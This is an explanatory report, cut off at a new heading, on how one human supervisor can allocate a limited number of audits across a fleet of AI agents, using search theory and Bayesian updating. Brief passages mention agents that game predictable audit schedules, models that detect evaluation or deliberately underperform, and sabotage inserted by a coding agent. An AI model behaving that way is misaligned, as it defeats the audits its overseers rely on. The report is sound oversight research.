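# Auditing many AI agents with one human supervisor: how to allocate a fixed number of audits, and what this can achieve

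## One supervisor, many agents and a fixed number of audits

Audit allocation is the problem of deciding which AI agents to inspect when one person is responsible for more agents than they have time to check. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, sending email, placing orders or editing files, and decides its own next step. Some agents stop after one task, while persistent agents keep their identity, memory or task from one day to the next. Foster (2026) lists persistence as one of four properties of such systems in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, along with autonomy, the pursuit of goals and an open environment.

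Consumers can already get persistent agents. The essay *The Dot and the Swarm* describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which connect to a user's email and financial records and act on what they find there even when the user is not watching. A business can run many agents at once, some for invoices, some for purchasing and dozens for customers' questions, and make one employee responsible for all of them. That employee cannot read everything the agents do and has to choose what to check.

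Most of the mathematics for allocating a fixed number of audits predates AI agents. It comes from search theory (how to look for something hidden), restless bandits (how to divide attention among processes that change while nobody watches them), inspection games (how to inspect someone who wants to avoid detection) and the statistics of sampling.

### The model

The supervisor has a fleet of N persistent agents. Time is divided into rounds, such as working days. In each round, every agent is either good or bad. An agent is bad if it is faulty, compromised by an outsider or acting against its instructions, whatever the cause. The supervisor cannot see which agents are bad, but can carry out B audits per round, the audit budget. An audit is a human inspection of one agent's recent work, and it ends in a flag or a clean result.

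An audit flags a bad agent with probability d, the detection probability, and a good agent with probability f, the false-alarm probability. Because audits can err in both ways, the supervisor never knows an agent's state for certain and instead holds a belief b about each agent, the current probability that it is bad. A flag raises b and a clean result lowers it. A good agent can also turn bad between audits, and the drift rate λ is the probability that this happens in one round. An allocation policy is a rule for choosing which agents to audit next, given everything known so far. The simplest is round-robin, which audits all the agents in a fixed rotation.

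One example will serve throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | agents in the fleet | 100 |
| B | audits in a round | 5 |
| d | chance that an audit flags a bad agent | 0.7 |
| f | chance that an audit flags a good agent | 0.1 |
| b | belief that a given agent is bad | changes with every audit |
| λ | chance that a good agent turns bad in one round | differs from case to case |

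Under round-robin, each agent is audited every N/B = 100/5 = 20 rounds, which is about a month of working days. If an agent turns bad at a random point in the rotation and stays bad, its next audit comes 10.5 rounds later on average, counting the round of the audit itself. Each audit has a 1 − d = 0.3 chance of missing the bad agent, and each miss adds 20 rounds. The expected number of misses before the first flag is (1 − d)/d, or about 0.43, so the average delay is 10.5 + 0.43 × 20, or roughly 19 rounds. Even if all 100 agents are good, five audits a day produce a false alarm every two days on average.

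After an agent is flagged, the supervisor can repair it (for example, by correcting its instructions or clearing a corrupted memory), restart it from a clean copy, restrict what it may do, or remove it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives an example of restriction for an agent that buys supplies. The software that coordinates the agent can reduce how much money the agent may commit on its own, or send every newly discovered supplier to a human for review. If the flag is false, these measures make a good agent lose working time, permissions or memory for nothing.

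### What the audits are for

Supervisors can want different things from the same five audits:

- finding bad agents, that is, flagging as many of them as possible for the audits spent;
- shortening the detection delay, the number of rounds between an agent turning bad and an audit flagging it;
- limiting harm, where a bad agent counts for more if it can do more damage;
- deterring misconduct by agents, or by people who control them, that take the chance of an audit into account;
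- estimating how much of the fleet is bad.

These goals conflict. Suppose the supervisor has one audit left today and two agents to choose from. One summarises meeting notes, and the supervisor's belief that it is bad is 0.30. If it is bad, it does $100 of damage a round. The other checks loan applications, with a belief of 0.02 and damage of $10,000 a round. Auditing the note-taker has a 21% chance of flagging a bad agent (0.7 × 0.30), against 1.4% for the loan checker. But auditing the note-taker prevents an expected $21 of damage a round, against $140 for the loan checker. The supervisor should therefore audit the note-taker to find more bad agents, but the loan checker to reduce losses. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the same pair of jobs to argue for watching high-stakes agents more closely, and complain that companies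 now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

Random audits can deter misbehaviour better than round-robin audits, but they detect it more slowly. Under round-robin, an agent that has just been audited can count on 19 rounds without another audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which designs a control system for long-lived personal agents, treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audit when the agent games them, so its scheduler randomises. If the supervisor instead draws five agents at random each round, every agent faces a 5% chance of an audit in every round. The average delay in detecting an agent that has turned bad then rises from 19 rounds to about 29 (1 / (0.05 × 0.7)), and an agent has a 36% chance of going 20 rounds without any audit. The longer delay is reasonable if some agents watch the schedule, but it brings no benefit if none do.

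Auditing the most suspicious agents is a poor way to estimate how many agents in the whole fleet are bad. If the supervisor audits the five most suspicious of 100 agents and flags three, that 60% rate is almost no guide to the other 95. A random sample is a better guide, but most of the audits go to good agents. If ten of the 100 agents are bad, five random audits include an average of 0.5 bad agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) relies on sampling for a similar purpose, to reveal systematic failures with modest resources. Its auditors question researchers about work that AI largely produced, to learn whether the researchers still understand it.

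A policy that is good at finding bad agents can also be slow to find some of them. If it always audits the agent believed most likely to be bad, it may leave an agent with a spotless record unaudited for months, and if that agent turns bad, detection will take a very long time. None of the five goals is correct in general. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which studies audits of applicants who may misreport their circumstances, defines an audit problem by three choices: the auditor's objective, whether the auditor adapts to the reports that come in, and whether a fixed budget or a price per audit limits the auditing.

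### Audits, approvals, monitoring and tests

An audit reviews work an agent has already done, whereas approval happens before the agent acts. *Agent-Native Applications* gives an example from purchasing. When an agent proposes a multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds its limit, the software stops the proposal and shows the procurement director the terms, the supporting evidence and the rule that triggered the review. The director approves, rejects or changes the contract, while routine reorders go ahead with no human involved. Approval can stop a bad action, which an audit cannot, but it misses everything below the limit. If an agent makes a long series of slightly bad small orders, none of them goes to the director, and only someone who reads a stretch of the agent's record will notice the problem.

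Automated monitoring, in which software watches all the agents all the time, now takes less computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which look for policy violations in an AI model's output, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the heavier analysis for the small share that looks risky. But somebody still has to judge what the software flags, and many alerts are false. In the model, monitoring therefore changes the supervisor's beliefs about where audits are most useful, but it doesn't change the budget B.

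*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring of a delegated task. Automated monitoring is continuous, approval is event-triggered, and audits, as this report defines them, are periodic.

Developers also test a model before release, but only once and before the agent has built up any memory of its job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this test cannot be enough, because designers of flexible agents cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, and because thorough tests of many-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can afford. The paper adds that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. An audit with a detection probability as high as 0.7 therefore probably has to cover the steps an agent took as well as its output.

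*BRA-Audit* (2026) addresses a related problem with a similar name. It also allocates a limited number of audits, but to points within a single joint run of several agents, where an error can spread from one agent to the next. The supervisor of a persistent fleet instead chooses which agents to audit each day.

### What persistence adds and what it costs

When the same agents work from one day to the next, the supervisor can use the record of past audits to decide which agents to audit. If the agents were new each day, that record would give only a general idea of how often agents go wrong. The system in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* depends on a record of each agent's work. For each task, a ledger stores what the agent reported, what a check observed and whether the check verified the result. At the end of each cycle, a review of that history promotes or demotes the agent and renews its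 budget.

A clean audit result becomes weaker evidence as it ages, but it remains useful. With a drift rate of 0.01 per round, an agent that was good at its last audit has an 82% chance of having stayed good through the next 20 rounds.

The drawback of persistence is that an agent carries a corrupted memory or a misread instruction into the next day's work, whereas a disposable agent's fault ends with its task. In the running example, a persistent agent's fault lasts 19 rounds on average before an audit flags it. Foster notes that accumulated state influences an agent's future behaviour and makes audits harder while the agent is in operation. Some harm also happens well within a single daily round. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

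### How many agents people supervise

The best large-scale figures come from OpenAI, which sells the tool being studied and so has a commercial interest in the results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted how many agents each user of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, ran at the same time in the week before June 11, 2026. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at once (67.4% of those on organisational accounts and 63.9% of individuals), and most of the rest never ran more than two. Inside OpenAI, where staff face no usage limits, only 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

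Developers report similar numbers in interviews. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at one research organisation who had long experience running several coding agents in parallel. They most commonly ran three at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who could hand small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer. When the same team gave 16 developers a dashboard, they supervised one more agent at peak on average and finished tickets 63% faster, but felt no significant gain in control over the agents. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, told an Irish Times columnist in 2026 that he hears talk of ten agents per engineer but runs no more than two or three himself.

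So a fleet of 100 is far more than most people handle today. But these counts are of agents that someone is actively directing, and an agent that works unattended in the background takes less of a person's attention. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on a stage of adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people look only at exceptions. He places Anthropic one stage before that.

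Robotaxis have already reached such ratios. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. These assistants advise the cars rather than audit them, as the title of Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) indicates. None of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often its assistants step in.

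Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research to describe how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They don't estimate this number, which they expect to vary with the goal and the field.

One person can audit three to six agents in an eight-hour day, judging by the checking times in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). For the paper, two trained annotators each checked 20 complete logs of AI research agents at work, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per log. One pass through the 20 logs took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per log. The running example's budget of five audits a day is therefore realistic. Checking all 100 agents daily would take 125 to 250 hours.

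Some checks are quicker, such as those in *AgentHop* (2026), where the median human check took 88 seconds. But each check covered only one benchmark item, and another AI model had already laid out the claims to verify. At the other extreme, Ruan and Zhang (2026) calculate in *AgentCity* how long it would take to audit one mission, a joint task that many agents carry out through 50 small software services. With three links per service and five minutes per link, the audit takes 12.5 hours. Four missions would take 50 person-hours to audit, while the agents might finish all four in under two hours. These inputs are assumptions and nobody timed an auditor, so the calculation is better evidence of how the work grows than of how long it takes. It also suggests that B and d are linked, because a supervisor who reads less of each log can do more audits but will presumably miss more.

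### Assumptions of the simplest model

The simplest model makes four assumptions, and dropping any one of them can change which policy is best.

In this setup, agents are independent, so the state of one carries no information about another. Real fleets, however, often consist of copies of one model with the same instructions, so a flag on one copy is a reason to suspect the rest.

Holding d and f fixed assumes that every audit is equally good, however tired the reviewer is and however well the fault is hidden. A detection probability of 0.7 also assumes that the reviewer makes a real effort. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they barely reviewed the code.

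This setup assumes that agents do not react to audits. Software faults occur regardless of the audit schedule, but an attacker who has taken over an agent may well take it into account. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on a test.

Finally, the supervisor can undo the harm once an audit has flagged the agent responsible. This is true of a draft email or a mistaken database entry. Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade, a deleted database and an email sent to an outsider as examples of irreversible acts, which the supervisor can't undo even if the next audit flags the agent.

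## What a single noisy audit reveals

Each audit changes the supervisor's belief about an agent, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. An audit has four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| | Flag | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is bad | bd | b(1 − d) |
| Agent is good | (1 − b)f | (1 − b)(1 − f) |

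A flag rules out the right-hand column, so the new belief is the bad agent's share of the left-hand column:

b after a flag = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

A clean result rules out the left-hand column, which gives:

b after a clean result = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Suppose the supervisor audits all 100 agents in the running example, starting with a belief of 0.05 that each one is bad. About five are bad, and the audits flag 3.5 of those on average, along with 9.5 of the 95 good agents. A flag therefore raises the belief to 3.5/13, or about 0.27. The other 87 agents get clean results, and 1.5 of them are bad, so a clean result lowers the belief to 1.5/87, or about 0.017.

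Repeated updates are easier to calculate with odds. A belief of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies the odds by d/f = 7, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f) = 1/3, so two clean results slightly more than cancel one flag. This assumes the agent does not turn bad between audits.

### Why one flag rarely justifies removal

At a belief of 0.27, an agent with one flag is still 2.7 times as likely to be good as bad, so a supervisor who removed every flagged agent would lose 2.7 good agents for each bad one. The ratio worsens as bad agents become rarer. A flag raises a starting belief of 0.01 only to 0.07. One flag makes an agent more likely bad than good only if the belief was above 1/8 before the audit.

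The right response also depends on what each mistake costs. If removing a good agent costs C and keeping a bad one costs L, removal has the lower expected cost once b, the belief that the agent is bad, exceeds C/(C + L). With C = $2,000 and L = $3,000, the threshold is 0.40. One flag leaves the belief below this threshold, but a second, independent flag raises it to 0.72. If keeping a bad agent would instead cost $10,000, the threshold drops to 0.17 and one flag is enough. Restricting an agent or auditing it again costs less than removing it, so either can make sense at a lower belief.

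Acting on every flag can be worse than doing nothing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges (language models that grade other models' work), found that systems that automatically revise work in response to unreliable criticism can make it worse, because the revisions introduce new defects.

Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure of an audit when bad agents are rare. At b = 0.05, the running example's audit gives the right answer 89% of the time. A reviewer who passed every agent without checking would be right 95% of the time but catch no bad agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts actual errors, which is the miss rate 1 − d.

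### Independent and persistent errors

If each audit errs independently of the others, repetition can make the result as reliable as the supervisor likes. The supervisor has to choose how many audits to do and how many flags to require. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes medical work by Lau on the same choice, in which a person counts as positive after at least k positive results in n tests. For the running example, with a starting belief of 0.05, some of the options are:

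| Rule | Bad agents caught | Good agents caught | Belief once the rule is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag in 1 audit | 70% | 10% | 0.27 |
| at least 1 flag in 2 | 91% | 19% | 0.20 |
| 2 flags in 2 | 49% | 1% | 0.72 |
| at least 2 flags in 3 | 78% | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| at least 3 flags in 5 | 84% | 0.9% | 0.84 |

These figures don't hold if the same mistake recurs. A reviewer who rereads the same log with the same checklist will probably overlook the same thing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this effect in medicine. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the infected people whom the first one missed.

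The extreme case is a fault that this kind of inspection cannot detect. Suppose that a share s = 0.2 of bad agents look exactly like good ones to the reviewer. An audit flags these agents only by chance, 10% of the time, which is the same rate as for good agents. For the overall detection probability to remain 0.7, an audit must flag the other 80% of bad agents with probability 0.85. Two audits then find real evidence against 78% of all bad agents and three against just under 80%. More audits cannot raise this share above 1 − s, or 80%. With independent errors, two audits would have flagged 91% of bad agents and three 97%.

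Hidden faults also limit how much clean results can reassure a supervisor. After five clean results in a row, a supervisor who assumes independent errors would lower the belief that an agent is bad from 0.05 to 0.0002. With s = 0.2, the correct belief is about 0.01, almost fifty times higher. Further clean results barely reduce it, because agents with hidden faults make up a growing share of the bad agents that still look clean, from 60% after one clean result to 90% after two.

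*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes the related conjecture that training a small model with a fixed, imperfect checker can reduce the errors the checker catches, but that the errors it accepts stay at the same level unless improvement elsewhere happens to reduce them too.

False alarms can persist too. An agent that does sound work but formats its records oddly may look suspicious in every audit. If 10% of good agents are always flagged, and audits of bad agents err independently, a second flag lowers the probability that the agent is bad from 0.27 to about 0.21, because bad agents sometimes pass an audit and these good agents never do.

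The best measurements of repeated errors come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

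Both results fit a standard formula from survey statistics, which *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies to repeated runs of an AI model. If W observations have a pairwise correlation ρ, they are equivalent to W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten observations are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and 500 to about 5. A human's repeated audits may be more or less correlated than an AI model's repeated runs, but the limit is still 1/ρ.

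Changing the kind of audit is usually better than repeating it. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* gives doctors the same advice for following up a positive screening test. A new reviewer is not always enough of a change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the most confident errors of one kind of automated grader and gave the same items to language models, which repeated the wrong answer in 96% of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from their general habits. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for AI reviewers. The defects found in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37–46% when different models did.

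A follow-up audit helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that a judge is most valuable when it reads evidence the worker did not use. For a purchasing agent, the supervisor might compare the orders with bank statements and deliveries rather than read the agent's log again. Omissions need particular care because a log may contain no trace of a step the agent skipped. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI judge of clinical text responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications.

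A supervisor can test for persistent errors by having two reviewers audit the same agents separately and later finding out which agents were actually bad. If the second reviewer misses 30% of bad agents overall but 60% of those the first reviewer missed, their errors are not independent.

### Depth against breadth

With only five audits a day, every repeat audit leaves another agent unaudited. Suppose the supervisor has four audits to use on four agents, each with a belief of 0.05. Auditing each agent once flags 0.14 bad agents on average (4 × 0.05 × 0.7). If the supervisor instead audits one agent four times, and the audits are independent, a bad agent is flagged at least once 99% of the time. But the chosen agent is bad only 5% of the time, so this flags just under 0.05 bad agents on average, about a third as many.

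Auditing a flagged agent again has a 19% chance of flagging a bad agent (0.27 × 0.7), compared with 3.5% for an agent not yet audited and 1.2% for one with a clean result. If errors are independent, it therefore makes sense to audit widely, re-audit the flagged agents and leave those with clean results. On average, auditing all 100 agents once and the flagged ones again takes 113 audits and leaves 3.4 agents with two flags, of which 2.45 are bad. This procedure misses about half of the bad agents because it requires two flags.

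The supervisor can also spend more time on one audit instead of repeating a short one. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) describes a simulated inspection task with a choice of this kind. A visual check is right with probability 0.70 and has a cost of 0.5, while a detailed test is right with probability 0.90 and has a cost of 2.0, the same as four visual checks. If the errors of the visual checks are independent and the majority decides, with ties split at random, four checks reach an accuracy of about 0.78. Three checks are equally accurate, because a fourth can affect the result only by turning a 2–1 majority into a tie, and such ties come equally often from right and wrong majorities. Matching the detailed test takes nine visual checks, at a total cost of 4.5.

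The detailed test is therefore better for judging one agent, but spreading the four visual checks over four agents can give more correct verdicts in total. If each agent is equally likely to be good or bad, a guess is right half the time. Checking four agents once each then gives 2.8 correct verdicts on average. Using the detailed test on one agent and guessing the other three gives 2.4, and checking one agent four times and guessing the other three gives 2.3.

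Checking many agents once each has this advantage only if a single short check can change a decision. If 30% of agents are bad, calling every agent good is right 70% of the time. A flag from a visual check raises the probability that an agent is bad to exactly 50%, so the supervisor gains nothing by acting on it. A flag from the detailed test raises it to 79%. It is therefore better to spread checks across many agents when they are about equally suspicious and one result is enough to trigger a useful response, such as a temporary restriction or a closer look. Spreading checks is also better when a check that misses a problem once tends to miss it again, since repeating the check would reveal little.

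### The inspection benchmark

Cooper and Velasquez's benchmark has 8 or 16 components, each faulty with probability 0.3. A program moves between them, chooses tests and finally labels each one sound or faulty. It earns 2 points for a correct "sound" label and 5 for a correct "faulty" label, and loses 5 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed fault. It also loses points for each test and move.

The paper's main question is how much a program should value information for its own sake. The proposed method minimises expected free energy, a quantity from active inference, which began as a theory of the brain. In this setting, that amounts to ordinary planning with a bonus for reducing uncertainty. The theory fixes the bonus's weight at 1 when information is measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so the weight needs no tuning. Cooper and Velasquez compared the method with planning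 without a bonus, planning with a bonus of weight 5, and a simple greedy program.

| Components | Method | Correct verdicts | Missed faults per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Greedy | 70.7% | 2.34 | −114.3 |
| 8 | Planning, no bonus | 73.0% | 0.07 | −17.9 |
| 8 | Expected free energy | 87.9% | 0.08 | −20.6 |
| 8 | Planning, bonus of weight 5 | 94.9% | 0.10 | −22.8 |
| 16 | Greedy | 70.0% | 4.81 | −237.5 |
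| 16 | Planning, no bonus | 78.2% | 0.26 | −46.1 |
| 16 | Expected free energy | 86.1% | 0.27 | −45.7 |
| 16 | Planning, bonus of weight 5 | 91.4% | 0.24 | −43.5 |

Cooper and Velasquez's results only partly support their claim that expected free energy gives the best trade-off between score and accuracy at both sizes. With 8 components, planning without a bonus scored clearly higher than expected free energy but gave many more wrong verdicts. With 16, planning with the larger bonus did better than expected free energy on both measures, although its score was higher by less than two standard errors. The greedy program's accuracy is about what it would get by declaring everything sound.

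The counts of missed faults are more useful to a supervisor. All three planning methods missed almost none, so they differed mainly in false alarms. With 8 components, planning without a bonus declared about two sound components faulty per run, compared with about 0.9 for expected free energy and about 0.3 for the larger bonus. Missed faults were rare because the penalty for one is so high that declaring a component faulty is the better choice whenever its probability of being faulty exceeds 0.11. Every component starts at 0.30, so tests serve mostly to clear sound components. One clean visual check lowers the probability only to 0.16, which is not enough to clear a component, while a clean detailed test lowers it to 0.05.

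The programs were also given the exact accuracy of their tests, which no supervisor has. In a separate diagnosis task with a true test accuracy of 0.80, Cooper and Velasquez gave the program wrong figures. With a figure of 0.85, correct diagnoses fell from 97.4% to 88.8% because the program stopped testing too early. A figure of 0.75 did no harm, but 0.65 did about as much harm as 0.85. A supervisor who is unsure of d should therefore use a slightly low estimate.

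### Graded scores and samples of work

A reviewer usually knows more than a flag can record. Suppose the reviewer gives one of three grades: clear problem, doubtful or nothing wrong. Bad agents get these grades with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and good agents with probabilities 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. If "clear problem" and "doubtful" both count as flags, d and f are still 0.7 and 0.1, and every flag raises a 0.05 belief that the agent is bad to 0.27. If the grades are kept separate, "clear problem" raises that belief to 0.57 and "doubtful" raises it only to 0.12. As before, each result multiplies the odds by its probability for a bad agent divided by its probability for a good one.

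A grade is only as useful as the supervisor's understanding of what it measures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a test in which one AI judge checked the same 100 clinical notes under two definitions of an error and measured error rates of 35.2% and 9.1%. An average over steps can also mislead. An agent that handles 99 invoices properly but pays the hundredth to a fraudster would average 99%. In Emadi's test of 50 chains of AI reasoning on school mathematics, 16% had mostly correct steps but a wrong final answer.

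Most audits cover only a sample of an agent's work, and the sample's size affects both d and f. Suppose a bad agent spoils 10% of its tasks, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the spoiled ones. Each randomly chosen task then has an 8% chance of exposing the agent, so the detection probability d for 15 tasks is 1 − 0.92^15, or 0.71. If the reviewer also wrongly objects to 0.7% of a good agent's tasks, the false-alarm probability f for 15 tasks is 0.10. Reading 30 tasks raises d to 0.92, but it also raises f to 0.19 unless the supervisor requires more than one objection before flagging an agent.

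Tasks from one agent are often alike, so 15 of them may reveal less than this calculation implies. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes how to measure such clustering in automatic checks of several answers to one prompt, using the correlation within each group. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 tasks give about as much information about an agent's error rate as four independent ones. Sampling across different kinds of task is better, and it is essential if the agent misbehaves on only one kind.

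### Where to inspect a long process

An agent's task may run to hundreds of steps, and the final output may reveal little about an error near the start. *The Critical Horizon* analyses this problem for factories and for AI reasoning. In Emadi's model, a process has H stages, and each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical signal that distinguishes good earlier work from bad. An error at stage t with initial signal strength Δ² therefore has a strength of at most η^(H − t)Δ² by the end. Detecting it from final results alone, with false-positive and false-negative rates that sum to at most ε, requires at least (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t)Δ²) completed runs.

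Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the furthest back from the end that n runs can reach:

critical horizon = ln(nΔ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers, Δ² = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.85. The horizon is about 48 stages, so final tests cannot reliably expose errors at the very beginning. One inspection halfway reduces the longest uninspected stretch to 25 stages. If η were 0.90, the horizon would exceed 70 stages and, according to the formula, no intermediate inspection would be needed.

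Even spacing protects best against the worst case when every stage blurs the signal equally. With m inspections over H stages, the longest stretch without an inspection is H/(m + 1) stages, rounded up. In a simulation with 20 stages and three inspections, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower than early, late or random placement. If some stages blur the signal more than others, each inspection should come as late as the permitted loss of signal allows, which puts inspections closer together where the loss is fastest. For the logs of about 155 actions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, four evenly spaced inspections would leave stretches of about 31 actions.

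An imperfect inspection can cover fewer stages than a perfect one. Emadi's extension to noisy inspections implies a loss of about six stages per inspection with η = 0.85 and the running example's d = 0.7 and f = 0.1.

The theory fits a supervisor's audit only loosely. It concerns using many comparable runs to learn which stage tends to cause failures, whereas an auditor often has one log to judge. For a single run with Δ² = 0.2, the formula gives a horizon of zero. The theory also establishes more firmly when final results are insufficient than when a given set of inspections is enough. Even spacing is therefore a reasonable default for a reviewer who cannot read a whole log and has no reason to suspect any part of it. The reviewer has reason to depart from even spacing if some steps, such as payments or deletions, can do much more damage than others.

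## Finding bad agents when agents do not change

If agents never change state (λ = 0), audit results never go out of date, and choosing whom to audit becomes a search for a stationary target. In the simplest version, exactly one agent is bad and there are no false alarms, so the first flag ends the search. An audit can still miss the bad agent, and the supervisor wants to minimize the expected hours of reviewing needed to find it.

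### The b × d / cost rule

The best policy is always to audit the agent with the largest b × d / cost, the chance that the next audit finds the bad agent divided by the hours the audit takes. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) credits this rule to the statistician David Blackwell and, independently, to Black's *Discrete Sequential Search* (1965).

Suppose there are three agents and every audit takes an hour. The last three columns give the chance, judged before the search begins, that each successive audit of an agent finds the bad one. Each repeat audit of an agent multiplies that chance by the miss rate, 1 − d.

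| Agent | b | d | Audit 1 | Audit 2 | Audit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Taking the largest remaining number each time gives the order B, A, C, A. Agent A is the most likely to be bad, but an audit of A would so often fail to detect this that B is audited first. This policy finds the bad agent after 3.6 audits on average, compared with 4.2 for a fixed rotation through A, B and C.

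The proof works by swapping neighbouring audits. Suppose a plan audits agent i and then agent j. Let p(i) and p(j) be the chances, from the table, that these audits find the bad agent, and let c(i) and c(j) be their costs. Swapping the two changes the total cost only if one of them ends the search. With i first, the supervisor saves the cost of auditing j with probability p(i), an expected saving of p(i) × c(j). With j first, the expected saving is p(j) × c(i). Auditing i first is therefore cheaper if p(i)/c(i) is larger than p(j)/c(j), and swapping any pair in the wrong order improves the plan. The supervisor can always carry out the resulting order, because an agent's ratio falls with each repeated audit, so its second audit never comes before its first.

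After each clean result, the supervisor only has to update b and apply the rule again. The update multiplies every remaining number in the table by the same factor, so their order stays the same. For example, a clean result for B lowers the belief that B is bad from 0.3 to 0.08 and raises the belief that A is bad from 0.5 to 0.66.

Black proved the result for the infinite sequence of possible audits by plotting the cumulative chance of success against cumulative cost. Each audit adds a triangle whose width is its cost and whose height is its chance of success. The expected cost is the area between the graph and the line at probability 1. Every plan with a finite expected cost uses the same triangles, so the area is smallest when the steepest come first.

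Black also observed that, on a logarithmic scale, the values for successive audits of one agent are equally spaced, so in a long search A receives about 65% of the audits, B 21% and C 14%. The reviewer spends most of their time on agents that are hard to judge, because each clean result provides so little information about them.

### Budgets and the limits of the rule

The supervisor does not need to know in advance how long the search can last. In *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, Kadane (1967) proved that the same ordering also gives the best chance of success within a fixed budget, as long as the budget runs out exactly at the end of an audit.

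If audits differ in length, the rule can leave some of the budget unused and miss a better combination. Suppose the supervisor has four hours. Auditing one agent takes three hours and has a 0.30 chance of success, while auditing either of two others takes two hours and has a 0.16 chance. The rule picks the three-hour audit because its chance of success per hour is higher (0.10 rather than 0.08), but the remaining hour is too short for another audit. Auditing the other two agents instead uses all four hours and raises the chance of success to 0.32.

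Kadane's result also requires that repeat audits of an agent yield no more per hour than earlier ones. This requirement fails if the reviewer has to spend two extra hours learning an agent's job before the first audit. With a detection probability of 0.5, the first audit then yields 0.5b in three hours, or 0.17b an hour, and the second yields 0.25b in one hour. Together they yield 0.19b an hour, so a supervisor who considers only the next audit undervalues auditing this agent.

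In the running example, if one of the 100 agents is bad and all look equally suspicious, the rule reduces to round-robin, because an agent with a clean result goes to the back of the queue. By Lidbetter's formula, the expected number of audits is N/d − (N − 1)/2, which is about 93, or the same 19 rounds as before, and no policy can achieve a lower expected number.

With several bad agents, the rule still maximises the expected number found in a given number of equally long audits if the agents are independent and the supervisor knows b and d. A clean result then lowers only the belief that the audited agent is bad. Finding all the bad agents takes much longer than finding one. Lidbetter's results imply that, even if audits never missed, finding a single bad agent among 100 would take 50.5 audits on average, and finding all five bad agents among 100 would take 84.

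Uncertainty about where faults tend to occur is a more serious problem for the rule. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, found that searching the most promising place remains optimal for a single hidden object even when the probabilities of its possible locations are uncertain. With several objects, the best policy may be very different, probably because each find then gives information about where the rest are. If faults may be concentrated in either purchasing or invoicing, an audit that helps to settle which one can be worth more than its own chance of finding a bad agent would suggest. The detection probability can also be uncertain, and Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, gives conditions under which a similar rule is still optimal.

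### Testing agents when audits give false alarms

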